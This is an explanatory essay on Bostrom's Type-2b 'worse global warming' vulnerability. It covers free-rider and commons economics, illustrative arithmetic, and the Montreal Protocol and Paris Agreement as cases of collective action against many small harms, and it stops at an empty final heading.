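# Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario: many small harms adding up to catastrophe

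## What Bostrom means by a Type-2b vulnerability

A Type-2b vulnerability is a technological danger in which a very large number of people each do a little damage, for ordinary reasons, and the combined damage ruins civilization. The term comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who circulated it as a working paper in 2018 and published the finished article in *Global Policy* in November 2019. The paper classifies the ways an invention could wreck the civilization that made it. Its example of Type-2b is "worse global warming", an imaginary Earth on which greenhouse gases warm the planet far more than they do on the real one.

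The category is part of a larger argument in which Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, whatever civilization invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful technology policy. He sees no way to put a ball back, because "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Contributors to the forum LessWrong trace an early version of this worry to Bertrand Russell, who asked the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whether a scientific society can go on existing or must bring itself to destruction.

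### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

A vulnerable world can therefore acquire the dangerous capability without catastrophe if it changes its institutions enough, and soon enough. Bostrom calls this outcome stabilization. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021) takes the same position in almost the same words.

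The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it now is, and Bostrom gives it three features:

1. *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavour.
2. *Limited global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states or for protecting global commons, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
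3. *Diverse motivations.* Many actors, states as well as people, act to a substantial degree from self-interest: money, power, status, comfort, convenience. A few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the term more broadly to include limited control over people within states, and he treats both kinds of anarchy as matters of degree. Even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder on its territory, which is tolerable while one murderer can kill only a few people.

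Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. No event in modern history has reached this scale. By his comparison, 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

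Under a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, the default outcome at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its future. Bostrom uses a lower threshold because he wants to know whether staying in the default condition could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. A catastrophe well short of extinction might be bad enough. For example, a person who values living in a sovereign state could still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

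These thresholds fit a war or a plague better than a slow accumulation of small harms. Damage that builds up over a century might hold the world's output far below what it could have been, yet output might never fall by half because the economy was growing in the meantime. The phrase "at least as bad as" allows such a loss to count if it is large enough, but anyone classifying a real case as Type-2b has to choose a baseline to measure the loss against.

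### Four types

Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability concerns how easy it is to cause mass destruction. In his "easy nukes" example, the physicist Leo Szilard finds in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard cannot keep the secret forever, and once it is out, people in the apocalyptic residual will use it on one city after another. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use for civilization to be at risk. Civilization may well survive if five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small bomb, but it probably will not if they can spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

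Type-2 vulnerabilities concern incentives and come in two forms. Bostrom's example of Type-2a is "safe first strike", a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Neither superpower can count on being able to retaliate, so whichever side fires first survives largely intact. Mutual fear might start the war even if neither side wanted it. His example of Type-2b is "worse global warming", in which no government or general has to make such a drastic decision.

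The last type is Type-0, "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the Earth. Bostrom thinks the chance of this is completely negligible, based on existing analyses, but analyses can be wrong. For example, the scientists behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

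Bostrom adds a condition to Type-0 that also helps identify Type-2b. The disaster must come from bad luck rather than failed coordination, meaning that the people involved would have gone ahead even if they could have decided together, because they believed the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Suppose a billion households use a product whose cumulative harm nobody suspects. Under this condition, the case looks more like Type-0, at least until the harm becomes known. It clearly becomes Type-2b once the households would prefer that everyone stopped but each still has a reason to continue.

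### The definition, piece by piece

A Type-2b vulnerability exists if, at some level of technology and under the semi-anarchic default condition, a great many actors have incentives to take a slightly damaging action, and those actions together cause civilizational devastation.

Bostrom defines Type-1 and Type-0 vulnerabilities by reference to "some technology", a particular thing that somebody discovers, but he defines the two Type-2 cases by a "level of technology", which is a looser phrase. It suits the climate example because greenhouse gases come from industry, transport, farming and electricity production all over the world, so no single invention is the black ball. A Type-2b danger may consist of a way of living that a certain stage of technology makes cheap.

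The actors are numerous and individually insignificant. Bostrom and van der Merwe give electricity users and drivers as examples. No driver can cause devastation alone, and one driver's decision to stop driving makes practically no difference, which is a large part of why so few stop.

A Type-2b vulnerability requires incentives that appeal to many people, such as money, status and convenience, because the harm occurs only if many people take part. Bostrom points out that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive a car or chop down a few trees chose to do so. People can respond to these incentives without being malicious or even unusually selfish.

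In a Type-2b vulnerability, the devastation comes from many contributions added together. This is also true of "easy nukes", since a single home-made bomb ruins one city, and it would take hundreds of people, acting without any coordination, to bring down civilization. The two cases differ in the size of each contribution and the sort of person who makes it. Blowing up a city, at great risk to oneself, takes very unusual values. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million may have such values and be impossible to deter, which would come to over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Those few are enough for a Type-1 vulnerability, but if the same share of humanity were the only people burning coal, the effect would be too small to notice.

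In both Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities, the actors have ordinary motives. In a Type-2a case, for example, a general who launches first to avoid being hit first is acting on a fear that most people in that position would feel. But Type-2a requires an actor who can devastate civilization with a single act, such as a nuclear strike, and Type-2b does not.

The line between Type-2a and Type-2b is blurry. In a note, Bostrom imagines a set of regimes that each kill much of their own population but only jointly reach the threshold of devastation. He classes this as a special case of Type-2a. So a case can still count as Type-2a when the harms of several actors add up, provided that each actor is powerful and does enormous damage. Bostrom gives no numbers for how many actors there must be, or how small each one's share of the harm must be, before a case becomes Type-2b.

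### Externalities, free riders and the commons

Much of this is familiar from economics, and Bostrom uses its vocabulary. An externality is an effect of a transaction on people outside it that the price doesn't reflect. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a short primer for the International Monetary Fund, notes that such effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large. Without a tax to correct the price, a driver pays for petrol but not for the warming it causes. A Type-2b vulnerability combines the two cases, because each purchase has a trivial effect but the total is ruinous.

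Free-riding means benefiting from other people's effort or restraint while contributing none. According to Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation arises when what I receive depends mainly on what others do, contributing would burden me more than it would benefit me, and my choice has little effect on theirs. I can then reason that I will get the benefit if the others hold back, whatever I do, and that my restraint won't produce it if they don't. Either way I am better off carrying on, but if enough people reason like this, everyone may end up worse off than if all had held back. Cooperation is harder in large groups. Cullity quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand could hardly do it, since each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

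The tragedy of the commons is the version with a shared resource that anyone may use. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Under the heading *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, he imagines a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from selling the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of −1 for the extra grazing, because everyone who uses the pasture shares that cost. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so do all the others.

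A variation on Hardin's arithmetic shows how the ruin comes about. Suppose a hundred herdsmen share the pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 unit but does 1.5 units of damage, spread evenly among all hundred. The owner bears only 0.015 of the damage, so he gains 0.985 by adding the animal, whatever the others do. But if all hundred add one, each gains 1 and loses 1.5, which leaves him 0.5 worse off than if nobody had. Any herdsman who then removed his extra animal while the others kept theirs would lose a further 0.985.

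Bostrom mentions a possible historical case in a note. According to Jared Diamond, the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. That would be something like a local Type-2b disaster, since many people caused the damage rather than a single culprit. The Easter Island story is disputed, however, and Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, refers readers to work by Boersema for a more accurate account.

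Type-2b is also broader than any of the three textbook ideas. In a free-rider problem, as Cullity defines it, all members of the group would be better off if everyone contributed. He thinks climate change fits this description for nations, which persist over time, but not for individuals. Most of the harm from the emissions of people who are now old and rich falls on those who are young, poor or not yet born, so the old and rich would not be better off if their whole generation had held back. Cullity calls the problem at this level "worse than that". Bostrom's definition covers both situations. It requires that the actors have incentives and that the total harm be devastating, but not that the people who do the damage also suffer it.

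The definition also doesn't specify how strong the incentives must be. Only the damage has to be slight, although in everyday examples, such as a car journey or a warmer house, the temptation is slight too. Bostrom argues separately that weak incentives might be enough. In "runaway mob", another of his Type-2b examples, the incentive is extremely strong. A crowd kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and grows more formidable with every recruit. Each person who joins adds only a little to its strength, and joins to stay alive.

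## The original case: a planet that warms far more

Bostrom starts from the real climate and changes the facts one at a time. In the forecasts he cites, the Earth warms by roughly 3°C to 4.5°C over this century if nobody does much about emissions. He treats that as harmful but not, by itself, as a threat to civilization. He then asks what would have to be different for the same cars, farms and power stations to threaten civilization.

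### The five changes

The largest change is to the planet's transient climate sensitivity, which is how much the average surface temperature rises over the medium term when something disturbs the climate, such as a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. If it were several times higher, the Earth would warm by 15°C or 20°C instead of 3°C. For comparison, the Earth was only about 6°C colder at the coldest point of the last ice age than just before industrialization.

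Higher sensitivity increases the damage but leaves private incentives almost unchanged. A litre of petrol costs the same and takes the driver just as far, and the driver's own share of the harm rises fivefold or more but is still tiny. On its own, higher sensitivity would also warn people earlier. Emissions that have warmed the real Earth by a little over 1°C would have warmed this one by more than 5°C, and governments might well have acted in response.

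If fossil fuel were more abundant and cheaper, people would burn more of it, and scarcity would take longer to push up its price. If clean energy cost more, giving up fossil fuel would be more expensive. Both changes widen the price gap between fossil and clean energy, which matters to a household choosing how to heat its rooms. If clean energy ever became cheaper, people would switch out of self-interest, and the vulnerability would end without anyone having to restrain them. Bostrom rules out this easiest solution by making clean energy expensive and technically difficult in his scenario.

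But cheap fuel could hardly cause the disaster without the climate's extra sensitivity. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming. If one doubling brings 3°C, reaching 15°C takes five doublings, or 32 times the starting concentration.

A delay between emissions and harm takes away the warning. In the scenario, greenhouse gases first build up with little visible effect, and then strong feedbacks make temperatures rise sharply. Before that rise, anyone who calls for cuts is asking people to give up money to prevent a harm they can't see. By the time they can see it, the gases are already in the air. Bostrom observes that countries need years to explain, negotiate and set up an agreement, while the time between a danger becoming clear to everyone and the last chance to deal with it could be short. If the danger leaves room for denial, that chance could even pass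 before everyone recognizes the danger.

Finally, he suggests that the scenario may need a world in which geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, is infeasible. Geoengineering might need far fewer participants than cutting emissions does, since a rich state that could cool the planet at a tolerable cost wouldn't have to persuade billions of drivers to emit less. Easy geoengineering would bring its own dangers, and elsewhere in the paper Bostrom advises against developing forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate. Such forms would replace a Type-2b vulnerability with something closer to Type-1.

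Bostrom doesn't estimate how many people would die at 15°C or how far output would fall. The damage would depend on more than temperature, since a rich and cooperative world could cope with warming that would ruin a poor and divided one. But 15°C is so far outside human experience that the example hardly depends on the exact figure.

### Complex life and the CFC version

In a note, Bostrom doubts that human civilization could have arisen on such a planet. Carbon dioxide stood at about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, roughly 500 million years ago, compared with about 410 when he wrote. He reasons that levels that high would presumably have seriously disrupted the evolution of complex life on a planet with such a sensitive climate.

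An increase in carbon dioxide from 410 to 4,000 parts per million is a little over three doublings. If each doubling added 15°C, the extra carbon dioxide would have made the Cambrian almost 50°C hotter than today. The Sun was a few per cent dimmer then, which would have offset part of this warming. But a climate that responds so strongly to carbon dioxide would probably respond strongly to other disturbances too, so its past would have included large temperature swings even with a dimmer Sun.

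Bostrom's less remote alternative involves chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry makes and nature hardly produces. Governments phased out these refrigerant and spray-can gases to protect the ozone layer, but they are also very potent greenhouse gases per kilogram. Bostrom imagines that industry had found CFCs useful on a far greater scale, and that they had dramatic, cumulative effects on the climate that appeared only after a delay.

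The Cambrian objection doesn't apply to the CFC version. Life has survived hundreds of millions of years of changing carbon dioxide levels, which is some evidence about how the planet reacts to carbon dioxide, but not about how it reacts to a molecule that was practically absent from the air before the twentieth century. The CFC version is therefore more useful for anyone looking for future Type-2b dangers, because a new substance or practice has no long safe history.

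### A small saving for everyone

The same paper gives a more abstract example that leaves out the physics. Bostrom imagines a private action, available to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income. If half the world's people take it, the side effects devastate civilization. Few people would take it at X = 0, but more would as X grows. Bostrom guesses that a small X, perhaps less than 1 per cent, would tempt at least half of humanity.

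He then discusses making people more altruistic so as to "raise the value of X". This is confusing, because altruism can't change how much money the action saves. He is using X both for the gain on offer, which depends on the technology, and for the breaking point, the gain at which half of people give in, which depends on their motives. Devastation follows whenever the gain on offer reaches the breaking point.

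Suppose a great moral improvement doubles the breaking point from 1 per cent of income to 2 per cent. If the action saves 0.5 per cent, too few people would have taken it to cause calamity even without the improvement. If it saves 5 per cent, more than half still take it. The improvement prevents calamity only when the action saves between 1 and 2 per cent.

How much protection this gives depends on how likely gains of that size are. For Type-1 dangers, where nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, Bostrom spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might then cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If gains are spread the same way, for illustration, between 0.01 and 100 per cent of income, half of them exceed a breaking point of 1 per cent. Doubling the breaking point lowers that share only to about 42 per cent,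 a small reduction for so large a change in human character. But a modest shift in motives could decide the outcome when the gain is close to the breaking point, and some published estimates put the cost of limiting real climate change at around 1 per cent of income.

Bostrom also thinks the shift would be hard to bring about, since advertisers, religious organizations, social movements and schools already compete to shape what people want. But he allows that slightly kinder people might help indirectly by supporting stronger institutions. Altruism may be more useful this way, because someone who abstains alone gives up 1 per cent of income without saving civilization, while a rule that binds everyone would prevent the collapse for the same individual sacrifice.

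### Would 1 per cent really tempt half of humanity?

Bostrom supports his guess by pointing to how little most people give to global charity. Newer figures roughly support him. In 2025 people gave away 1 per cent of their income on average, according to *Donor Insights*, part of the Charities Aid Foundation's World Giving Report. This includes giving to all causes, with 41 per cent of the value going directly to people in need, 38 per cent to charities and 21 per cent to religious organizations. Four in ten people gave nothing, and a generous minority tends to pull up the average, so the median person probably gave less than 1 per cent, and presumably much less to strangers abroad.

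CAF found average giving of 0.6 per cent in countries where less than half the population feels a strong sense of belonging to the local community, and 1.7 per cent where more than 80 per cent do. Generosity in real populations therefore varies by more than the doubling in the example. However, the link between belonging and giving is only a correlation, and kindness to neighbours may not extend to the whole world.

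People also promise more than they give. In surveys, large majorities around the world say they would contribute 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming. Kevin Tiede and colleagues at the University of Erfurt asked people in an experiment whether they would donate that much to the conservation charity WWF, and then gave them the chance. Milligan (2026) reports in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* that 37 per cent said yes and 4 per cent donated. Tiede cautions that the figures aren't directly comparable, and that more time and a choice of recipient might have raised donations. Even if five times as many people had donated, four-fifths of the participants would have kept their money.

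Two further experiments bear on whether information can change this. Participants who learned that 68 per cent of people were willing to contribute became more willing themselves, but Milligan reports no obvious effect on what they donated. The researchers recommend convenience and subsidies, among other measures. In the income example, these two would reduce the gain from the harmful choice without changing the breaking point.

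All of this evidence concerns giving, while the income example concerns doing harm. Bostrom notes that people may sacrifice substantially more to avoid contributing to a global bad than to contribute to a global good, which would put the breaking point higher than the evidence on charity suggests. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, provides support for a modest effect, pooling 39 experiments in which one person decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. People left the recipient 27.5 per cent when they held the money first and chose how much to give, and 35.5 per cent when the recipient held it first and they chose how much to take. If the breaking point rose in the same proportion, which is a big assumption, 1 per cent would become about 1.3 per cent.

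In those games the victim is usually a single recipient. Experiments with groups are less encouraging. In Andreoni's *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, people in groups of five divided tokens between a private account and a shared one. Some read that a token in the shared account would benefit the others, and some read that a token in the private account would cost the others money. The payoffs were the same, but people contributed more to the shared account when they read about the benefit. Telling people that they are harming a group may therefore restrain them less than telling them they could help it.

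Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Jaume García-Segarra and Alexander Ritschel ran a harsher test, the "Big Robber" game, described in *Selfish to the Masses*. In a laboratory experiment with 640 participants, they let people take up to half the earnings of 16 others, worth about 100 euros. More than half took the maximum and almost none declined, although the same people behaved generously in games with one partner. According to the University of Zurich, a dislike of inequality restrains people less when they take a given sum from a large group, because the resulting inequality with each victim is proportionally smaller. In a Type-2b case, there are billions of victims. This evidence makes the guess of 1 per cent look reasonable, though none of the participants thought civilization was at stake.

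### How much harm one act does

The following numbers are an illustration and not Bostrom's. Suppose that 8 billion people earn $20,000 a year each, which makes world income $160 trillion. Four billion of them take an action that saves them $200, or 1 per cent of their income, and world income halves. (A single year's loss falls short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but it is enough for the arithmetic.)

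If the harm is additive, meaning that every act does the same amount of damage, each act causes $20,000 of the $80 trillion loss. That damage is spread over 8 billion people, so the actor loses only $0.0000025. The $200 gain is 80 million times that loss, so a purely selfish person takes the money.

Each act destroys only one part in 8 billion of world income, but that is as much as an average person earns in a year and a hundred times what the actor gains. "Slightly damaging", in the definition of Type-2b, therefore can't mean that the damage is slight by everyday standards. Anyone who valued a stranger's dollar at more than one cent of their own would refuse the $200 if they knew and believed these figures. For half of humanity to accept it, people must either care very little about strangers or fail to see the harm, which is easy to miss when each person loses only $0.0000025.

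If the harm instead has a threshold, one person's act matters only when it determines whether the threshold is reached. Suppose that nothing happens until the four-billionth person acts, and then world income halves at once. If 3 billion or 5 billion people act, a single person's choice changes nothing. Bostrom's income example fits either reading, because he says only that devastation follows if half the world's population takes the action.

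In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Kagan opens with a simple case in which the harm clearly depends on one person's act: a factory owner's waste kills a girl downstream. When many people contribute to a harm, Kagan argues, some contribution must trigger it, so each has some chance of being the trigger, and that chance counts against it. In the illustration, someone who thinks every final number of actors up to 8 billion is equally likely has a 1 in 8 billion chance of triggering an $80 trillion loss. The expected damage is $10,000, still fifty times the gain. If the number is sure to fall within a range of 200 million around the threshold, the expected damage rises to $400,000. If it is sure to end up far above or below the threshold, the expected damage is zero.

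Julia Nefsky disputes Kagan's answer, arguing that in some cases no single step seems to make things any worse, as when someone removes grains from a heap one by one. Nefsky's examples in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* include ordinary purchases, where it is doubtful that one more or less affects the outcome. This objection is stronger for harms that exist only if people feel them than for lost income, which adds up whether or not anybody notices losing a fraction of a cent.

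### Why one actor's caution achieves almost nothing

Bostrom says that one actor choosing to be more careful would do "basically nothing" about a Type-2b vulnerability. In the additive version, a person who turns down the $200 spares the world $20,000 of damage, a hundred times what they give up, but world income still falls by $79.99999998 trillion. In the threshold version, if 5 billion people are acting, more than a billion of them have to stop before anything improves. In real fuel markets, abstaining may have even less effect, because when one person buys less fuel, it becomes slightly cheaper for everyone else.

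No single actor can prevent the catastrophe by holding back in a Type-2b case, whereas in a Type-0 case one laboratory that pauses to check its calculations might prevent the accident, provided that no less careful laboratory follows. Bostrom adds that appeals for voluntary restraint may not be very effective when the risk is an externality.

The calculation is different for an actor large enough to suffer a noticeable share of the damage it causes. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people has 80 million, of whom half would take the action. A ban costs them $8 billion in lost savings. If harm is additive, the ban prevents $800 billion of damage worldwide, and the country's 1 per cent share of that is also $8 billion. Any larger country would gain from a ban even if no other country followed. But if the action saved people 10 per cent of their income, a country would need 10 per cent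 of the world's population to break even, and only India and China are that large.

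## Ozone and carbon dioxide: what treaties can do about many small harms

Bostrom's remedy for a Type-2b vulnerability is fairly mild inside a country and demanding between countries. In "worse global warming", as Bostrom points out, the police don't have to stop polluters in advance. Dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up, so a state can fine polluters afterwards and can miss a few without disaster. A government that wants people to burn less coal needs only meters, inspectors and a tax office. A state facing a Type-1 danger can't miss anyone, because a single bomb-maker can destroy a city. For that case he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that streams sound and video to monitoring software.

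A government also has to want its citizens to burn less fuel. Perfect enforcement doesn't help if the government never passes the law, and each government has the herdsman's reason not to, since its own citizens pay for the cuts while most of the benefit goes to foreigners. Bostrom's answer is global governance strong enough to compel every state to act. He says this could be a strong multilateral body or a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency, and it could leave states free to disagree about everything less serious.

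Bostrom makes an exception for cases like the "runaway mob", where punishment afterwards may come too late. The mob gets harder to police with every person it frightens into joining, whereas a polluter who escapes a fine doesn't weaken the tax office. Many states already struggle against organized crime, and Bostrom imagines an invention, perhaps a cryptographic system of rewards, that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger or do much more damage. Stopping them might take powers of surveillance and social control that no state has ever had. Such powers may also be needed wherever the harmful act is very hard to observe.

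### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone depletion was slow and measurable, and the treaty that dealt with it is the best evidence of what states can do without a world authority. Refrigerator manufacturers adopted CFCs around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide used earlier. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners, insulating foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, destroying the ozone that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. They soon tightened this to a near-total phase-out by 1996 for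 industrial countries and by 2010 for poorer ones.

CFCs had hundreds of millions of users, but a small group of chemical companies produced nearly all of them, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could control CFCs by regulating these producers, without asking any household to give up its refrigerator.

The United States, the largest user, also had a strong reason to act alone. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, even if no other country joined. The country was big enough to gain from its own ban, and the gain was so large that it had little reason to free-ride.

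Substitutes kept the cost down. Companies moved from CFCs to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do none, so the firms that lost one market could sell into the next. But HFCs are very powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that this should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The earlier substitution had moved part of the harm from the ozone layer to the climate, and governments could correct this because they already had a treaty to amend.

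The treaty used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members, or import certain products containing them from non-members. How much this hurts an outsider depends on how many others have joined. In an invented example, a country saves $10 million a year by staying out, and its trade in these goods is worth $50 million a year. Joining ends its trade with non-members, and staying out ends its trade with members. If members account for 60 per cent of the trade, the two choices are equal, because joining preserves $30 million in trade, while staying out preserves $20 million and saves $10 million. The country does better to join only when the members' share is higher than that. The treaty would take effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the bans were likely to put strong pressure on non-members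 from the start.

Poorer countries got extra time and money. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps these countries comply in 2027–2029. Of this, $360 million is new and the rest is carried over. The total comes to about $230 million a year, which is tiny by the standards of climate finance.

Every country has ratified the treaty, and the Secretariat credits it with phasing out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The last full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (World Meteorological Organization (WMO), *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. A single year's ozone hole is a poor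 guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the biggest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The US agency NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

Paul Young and colleagues modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol in *Nature* in 2021, with CFC use growing throughout the century. Ultraviolet light damages plants, which then absorb less carbon. In the model, plants and soils held 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, enough to add 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and raise the global temperature by 0.5–1.0°C. The CFCs themselves would have caused further warming. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much ultraviolet light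 stunts plant growth. The researchers also assumed that people would keep using more CFCs for decades as the damage mounted, which they might not have done.

Enforcement has been imperfect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after China cracked down. Another gap comes from CFCs and similar substances used as raw material for other chemicals. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the treaty exempts these substances on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. They now project 3.6 per cent. Without new measures, these emissions could delay the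 ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

A delay of a decade is bad, but it fits Bostrom's view that a few polluters can evade controls without causing disaster. Catching the rest requires some surveillance, though of the air rather than of people, and even that is politically awkward. At the 2026 meeting, members discussed the gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. They agreed on voluntary data-sharing and more research, but not on new monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade.

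### Carbon dioxide

The UN Environment Programme's 2026 Emissions Gap Report, reprinted in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 7 tonnes per person. Every five years of emissions at this rate adds around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. The average person's emissions in a year therefore add about 2.4 trillionths of a degree.

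Fossil fuels are harder to phase out than CFCs partly because they still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some of the producers are states that depend on selling them. DuPont could sell the replacement for CFCs, while oil exporters mostly can't sell the replacements for oil. The number of emitters can't be the whole difference, since CFCs also had many users, and governments could in principle control carbon where coal, oil and gas are extracted.

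Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement requires its compliance committee to be "non-punitive". It has no trade bans against outsiders, and a member can leave on a year's notice. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Bostrom had described the general hazard that by the time one recalcitrant nation is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The countries that stay also disagree with one another. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, dozens of nations objected to a final text that left out fossil fuels, as reported in PBS News' *Experts say failed climate talks could worsen inequality, but progress not stalled* (2026).

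UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Pledges lower this only to 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The new national plans would cut emissions by 11–15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's most ambitious remaining path requires a 45 per cent cut, and even then warming would exceed 1.5°C before returning to it. Still, projections were 3°C or more when countries signed the Paris Agreement. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that efforts to curb emissions had achieved little on a global scale, but UNEP now finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

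### Making the harmful choice unprofitable

Some of that improvement came from technology. Bostrom recommends steering technology through "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or at least not long after. He argues that this partial remedy can provide more time, but can't by itself deal with a long-lasting vulnerability if protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. He rejects stopping technology altogether, because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

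Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, and Chinese factories later expanded to meet the growing demand. Solar panels have tended to get about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, cut the price by about 90 per cent. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, and that 91 per cent of the renewable capacity commissioned in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative.

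In Bostrom's income example, cheaper clean technology lowers the gain from the harmful act, and for a growing number of purchases that gain is now negative. A utility that builds a solar farm because it is cheaper has reason to build it even if other countries are free-riding. The early subsidies were themselves a public good, which countries could have left to others to provide, but a few governments were enough to pay for them without a treaty binding two hundred countries.

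Bostrom's examples of steering mostly concern dangers such as weapons and pathogens, where a harmless alternative does little to stop someone who wants to destroy a city. In a Type-2b case hardly anyone wants the damage, so steering is probably a stronger remedy there than his general discussion suggests.

Progress has still been partial. UNEP notes that solar and wind have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, yet emissions remain near their record. A new solar farm can be cheaper than a new coal plant without displacing an existing one, which has to cover only its fuel and running costs. Cement, aviation and cattle have no equally cheap replacement. Progress also depended partly on luck, since the laws of physics might not have allowed cheap solar power, and Bostrom stipulates that they don't in "worse global warming".

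In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random and then tries to police the results. Ćirković would rather map the "tech tree", the network of possible technologies and what each depends on, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones (Bostrom's "black balls") in advance and avoid developing them.

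CFCs and carbon dioxide both pose problems for this proposal. Manufacturers chose CFCs for their safety more than forty years before anyone linked them to ozone loss, so a map drawn in 1930 would probably have marked them white. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but people went on burning coal because it was profitable. Ćirković concedes that harms which arise through society and culture may be extremely hard to predict. Even a good map would not change the incentives, though governments might use it to choose which substitutes to subsidize, and start decades earlier.

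### Does the ozone treaty refute the hypothesis?

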